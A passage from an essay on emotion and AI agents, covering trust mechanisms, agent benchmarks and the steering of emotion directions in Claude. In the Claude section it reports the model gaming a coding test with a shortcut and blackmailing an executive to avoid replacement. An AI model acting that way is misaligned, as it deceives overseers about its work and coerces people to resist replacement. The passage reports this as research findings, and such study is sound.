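This holds when δ is at least one-half. No guilt is necessary, and a machine that can plan ahead could work it out. If δ is 0.9, Ben's future with Ann is worth 90 to him. But if a single round has ten times the usual stakes, betraying her gains him 100, and reputation fails to protect her when the stakes are highest. It also fails when they will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened. Frank's theory was supposed to explain these one-off cases.

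An enforceable contract can substitute for guilt even in a single meeting. A fine of more than 10 for betrayal would change Ben's choice in the same way. If a court could prove only one betrayal in five, the fine would have to exceed 50, and if nobody could ever prove betrayal, no fine would be enough. A contract also covers only what the parties thought of. Players of Diplomacy don't have this substitute, because no promise in the game is binding.

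Machines may have a third option, since one program can sometimes read another's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program could follow the rule "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". Two copies would cooperate, and neither could gain by switching to a rule that defects, because their code would no longer match and the other would defect too. In the trust game, Ann could check that Ben's program returns what she gives it. This would work even if they never met again and nobody else was watching.

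| Mechanism | Works for a single meeting | Works if nobody could prove a betrayal | Works in situations nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt that the partner can detect | Yes | Yes | Often, if the person sees the act as a betrayal |
| Reputation | Only if others hear about it | No | Sometimes, if others see the act as a betrayal |
| Enforceable contract | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Readable code | Yes | Yes | Only if the code's behaviour there is predictable |

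Readable code comes closest to what Frank had in mind, and it could be harder to fake than a blush. It is therefore the best reason to think that a machine could be trustworthy in one-off cases without feeling guilt. But Ann must know that the code she reads is the code that will run, and that Ben won't change it afterwards. Requiring the two programs to be identical is also too strict, because two honest programs written differently would fail to cooperate, much as two Hanabi players with different conventions fail to understand each other.

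A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and there is no simple way to tell from them what the network will do. Even the developer of the Go program KataGo could not be sure why it misjudged rings of stones. It would be harder to tell from a network's parameters whether it would keep a promise.

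## AI agents at work outside closed games

Developers now run language models as agents, which work towards a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent may plan a research project or run a small shop. Such work has vaguer aims than chess, more things that could matter, and often no rule for when it is finished. It should therefore exercise more of the functions that emotion serves in people.

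### What goes wrong

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

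An agent that relies on its first attempt may be setting priorities badly, stopping when it should improve the work, as if it accepted too low a standard under Simon's satisficing rule. A person might go back because the draft still bothered them. The agent may also stop too early because it can't tell that its draft is poor, much as KataGo failed to defend its rings of stones because it misjudged them. The models' preference for their own weaker output supports this second explanation. An agent that picks the worse of two versions would gain little from an urge to keep revising.

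Trouble picking out the key findings is more clearly a problem of relevance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An alarm that drew attention to the missing answers would not have helped, because the agent had already noticed them but had not recognised that its own setting was the cause.

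Some failures are hard to classify. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed its chart with information, while a human designer made a simple one. The model may have been unable to identify what to leave out, or it may just not have been very good at design. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at those that called for judgement. They had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

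METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, looked at this difference more systematically in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It scored tasks for messiness by counting how many of 16 features they had, such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length alone would predict. But models had improved at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness did not seem to be a separate barrier. The study's tasks were still fairly tidy, since none had more than eight of the features, and METR thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

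Tests based on paid work have a similar limit. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an AI could do a whole job. One is the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at first matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent. Newer models and better supporting software produced this rise, which suggests that agents had failed at least some projects because they lacked ordinary skill.

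An agent doing research has more freedom in how it works. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. They may have lacked curiosity, judgement about which results matter, or technical ability, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The researchers had fixed the measure of success, so the agents did not have to choose a goal.

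Running a business comes closer to the demands Simon had in mind, because orders, prices and complaints compete for attention over a long period. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models manage a simulated vending machine. Even models that usually made a profit had runs in which they misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got caught up in a side issue, and they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when a model's working memory filled up. Forgetting an order resembles the failure of Shallice and Burgess's patients to return to some errands, and getting caught up in a side issue is a failure to prioritize. Later models have run similar businesses much more profitably, so neither failure shows a permanent limitation.

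### Who supplies the queue and the interrupt

A language model runs only when a harness calls it. A harness is the kind of software that passes a model the screen in ARC-AGI-3. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, and stops. The harness then runs any requested tool and calls the model again with the result. Much of what emotion does in Simon's theory can therefore happen outside the model.

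| Function | Common substitute | Who decides how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | A request from a person, or a timer | The person who makes the request or sets the timer |
| Remembering postponed needs | A task list that the harness shows to the model | Often the model, which writes the list |
| Interrupting | A trigger, such as a new email or a failed test, or a person who presses "stop" | Whoever chooses the triggers, or the person watching |
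| Giving up | A limit on time, text or money | Whoever sets the limit |
| Selecting the final objective | Instructions | The user and the developer |

These substitutes work well where someone can say in advance what should count. A timer that starts an agent every morning works like a prompt given to a patient who rarely starts anything unaided. A trigger can also work as a true interrupt if the harness stops the model mid-text, but a harness that waits for the model to finish is only polling.

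Delivering an interruption is much easier than deciding what deserves one. If every email triggers the agent, it will waste time on newsletters. If only emails with "urgent" in the subject line trigger it, it will miss a polite note from a customer who is about to leave. Alvarado and her colleagues raised this difficulty about designers who must foresee every conflict. A language model can reduce it by reading each message and judging how much it matters. The harness then provides the alarm and the model acts as Sloman's filter, which depends on how well the model judges relevance.

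In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. When a customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of a soft drink that cost about 15 dollars online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It had all the information it needed but did not treat the offer as a reason to act immediately. The usual remedy is for people to notice what is going wrong and write rules to prevent it. In a second phase, Anthropic gave the model better tools and made it follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the shop did better.

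Whether a person is still part of the system matters for an argument about emotion. If the user of a coding agent gets uneasy, stops it and tells it to try something else, the user's emotion has caused the interruption, so the agent's success is not evidence that such work can be done without emotion. If a timer or another program had stopped the agent instead, its success would be evidence of that.

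### "Panic" in Pokémon

A second difficulty is that Deep Blue clearly had no emotions, but language models may have acquired something that works like emotion, even though nobody designed it. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and representing fear or anger helps to predict what a frightened or angry person will write next.

Google's technical report on its model Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a possible case. An independent engineer had the model play Pokémon, a video game in which the player leads a team of creatures through battles. When the creatures were low on health, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape. According to the report, the model seemed to "panic" and its reasoning became visibly worse. For long stretches, it stopped using a tool for finding its way around the map. Viewers of the live stream learned to recognise these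 episodes.

The episodes resemble one of Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes, in which a threat narrows the options for a while. But nobody altered the panic to see whether the play improved. Low health makes the game harder, so it could have caused both the anxious text and the poor reasoning. If the panic did affect the play, it apparently made the play worse. Putting healing first was sensible, but a simple rule could have done that without making the model stop using its map tool. Sloman would probably call the panic a disturbance in a useful mechanism, comparable to thrashing.

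### Altering emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic altered the states they were studying in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They began with 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left a direction in the model's internal space for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate".

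They could then measure how strongly each direction was active, or push the model along it. If *h* is the model's internal state at some point in a text, *v* is the direction for an emotion, scaled to length 1, and *n* is the typical length of *h*, the push replaces *h* with

$$h' = h + s\,n\,v$$

A negative strength *s* means a push away from the emotion. At a strength of 0.05, the push is 5 per cent as long as a typical state.

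The "desperate" direction became active in situations where a person might feel desperate. In one coding session, its activation rose when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of text and still had work to do. In another, it rose each time the model's code failed a test. Simon expected an interruption in roughly these conditions, when a resource is running low or a deadline is near.

In the coding test, the model had to write code that adds up a list of numbers, but the time limit for the longest list was too short for any program that works on all lists. The model could admit this, or it could use a shortcut that relied on the test's numbers being evenly spaced and gave wrong answers for some other lists. In a second experiment, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant at a company. It learned from the emails that another AI would soon replace it and that the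 executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often the model took the shortcut or blackmailed the executive, with pushes of strength 0.05.

| Push | Took the shortcut | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |

A slight push towards "angry" increased blackmail, but a strong one reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage. Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

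Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Adding "blissful" to the model's processing of an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. If two activities were evenly matched at first, a 212-point rise for one would mean that the model picked it about 77 per cent of the time.

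The researchers altered the state and Claude's choices changed. The recordings of chess players' faces and skin could not provide this kind of evidence. In the coding test, the "desperate" direction affected the model's priorities, changing whether it kept to the purpose of the task or did whatever would pass. It left no visible signs of desperation in the text, so a model's words are a poor guide to these states. A similar state may still be influencing an agent whose reasoning shows nothing like Gemini's panic.

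The experiments do not show that the model needs these states to work well. A state can influence an agent's choices without improving them, and in both experiments pushing the model towards "desperate" made its behaviour worse. No honest program could pass the coding test, so the results also don't show whether suppressing the "desperate" direction would make Claude solve fewer ordinary problems. Sofroniew and colleagues add that the same method could extract many concepts unrelated to emotion, and that they do not regard emotion concepts as special.

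The states also differ from human emotions in how long they last. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the directions in Claude mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the emotions of the user or a character in a story. The researchers trained a detector to find a speaker's lasting, unexpressed emotion. It did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion.

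Claude may still be able to keep to a new priority after an alarm has passed, because each time it produces a word it can look back at the earlier text and recover what made the situation alarming. If so, this ability substitutes for a lasting mood. It would fail if the software running Claude shortened the history and left out the alarming part.

The directions were active in similar ways before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant, which suggests that the model learned them mainly from human writing. Claude's success at an open-ended task therefore can't be added to Deep Blue's as an example of something done without emotion until someone shows that the model does as well without these states.

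### Adding emotion to an agent

Another approach is to add something like emotion to an agent and see whether it does better. Some of the older comparisons in the survey by Li and colleagues do not test this. A memory network that stored an emotional label with each item beat a version without labels, by 51.1 to 46.1 per cent on one dataset, but its task was to recognise emotions. Another study tested the display of emotion rather than its use in control. People found a robot that apologised and showed emotion during an assembly task more personable than a neutral robot, but the emotional robot took much longer to finish.

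In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to change how an agent controls its behavior. They adjusted the internal state of a small language model along three scales: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is, and how in control it makes a person feel. They then used the model in an agent with a planner that wrote a plan, a decider that judged whether to revise it, and an executor that carried it out.

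Moderate settings usually worked best. A slight increase in the sense of control raised the agent's success rate by 28 per cent relative to the neutral version. If the neutral version succeeded 25 per cent of the time, for example, the adjusted version would succeed 32 per cent of the time. A slight increase in intensity raised the success rate by 16.7 per cent and made the agent revise its plans 46 per cent less often. The executor, which mostly used tools, changed least. This fits the idea that emotion affects when an agent persists with a plan more than how it carries out a step.

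But the comparison was biased in favour of emotion, because Sun and colleagues tried several settings on each scale and reported the best one, judged on the same tasks. If six settings had no effect and chance typically moved each score by 3 percentage points, the best of the six would still score nearly 4 points too high on average. The researchers did find that adjusting randomly chosen features of the model had much less effect, but they checked this only on a logic test, not on the agent. This result makes it likely that the features they selected matter for reasoning. It does not show how much the best setting helps, because large adjustments in the wrong direction also produced big changes by making the model worse.

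*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) accounted for chance more carefully. It applied the method from the Claude study to a small model built for computer security and tested it on 171 steps from standard security exercises, of which the model normally solved about 27. A push towards "calm" raised the score by 6.4 percentage points in the first run, but by an average of only 2.1 points over ten runs. "Desperate" gained 2.0 points and "serene" 1.6, and all three average gains were within the margin of error. "Vigilant", which might be expected to help with security work, scored slightly below the unaltered model. A push towards "docile", used as a placebo, lowered the score by 0.7 points, but "docile" is also an emotion word and so not a neutral comparison.

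The best result came from an agent that chose which emotion to apply at every step. It read the latest part of its work and applied "desperate" for cryptography problems, "serene" for reverse engineering, and "calm" for everything else. This raised the score by 4.2 points, or about seven more steps solved, which was more than the margin of error.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues matched emotions to types of problem using earlier results on the same 171 steps, so the agent may do less well on new ones. They ran the agent and the unaltered model on different machines. The agent's 1.9-point lead over constant calm could be chance, and they did not test an agent that switched between emotions at random. The agent also chose emotions by the type of problem, whereas fear or frustration responds to what has just happened, such as a third failed attempt. The researchers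 suggest using recent failures and the remaining budget as cues in future, which would come much closer to what Simon described.

The two studies that pushed models towards "desperate" also show that whether the push seems to help depends on the scoring. In the security exercises, only a correct answer counted, and a slight push may have helped. In Anthropic's coding test, which no program could pass legitimately, the push led to cheating. Counting only passes would have made that cheating look like an improvement.

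A fair comparison would need new tasks on which setbacks and competing demands matter. It would also need a rival version without the emotion, tuned just as much and allowed to use ordinary methods, such as a rule for when to abandon a plan. Liu and colleagues came closer to this in their grid world, where they compared the learned priorities with hand-written rules and with direct training for survival, which did best.
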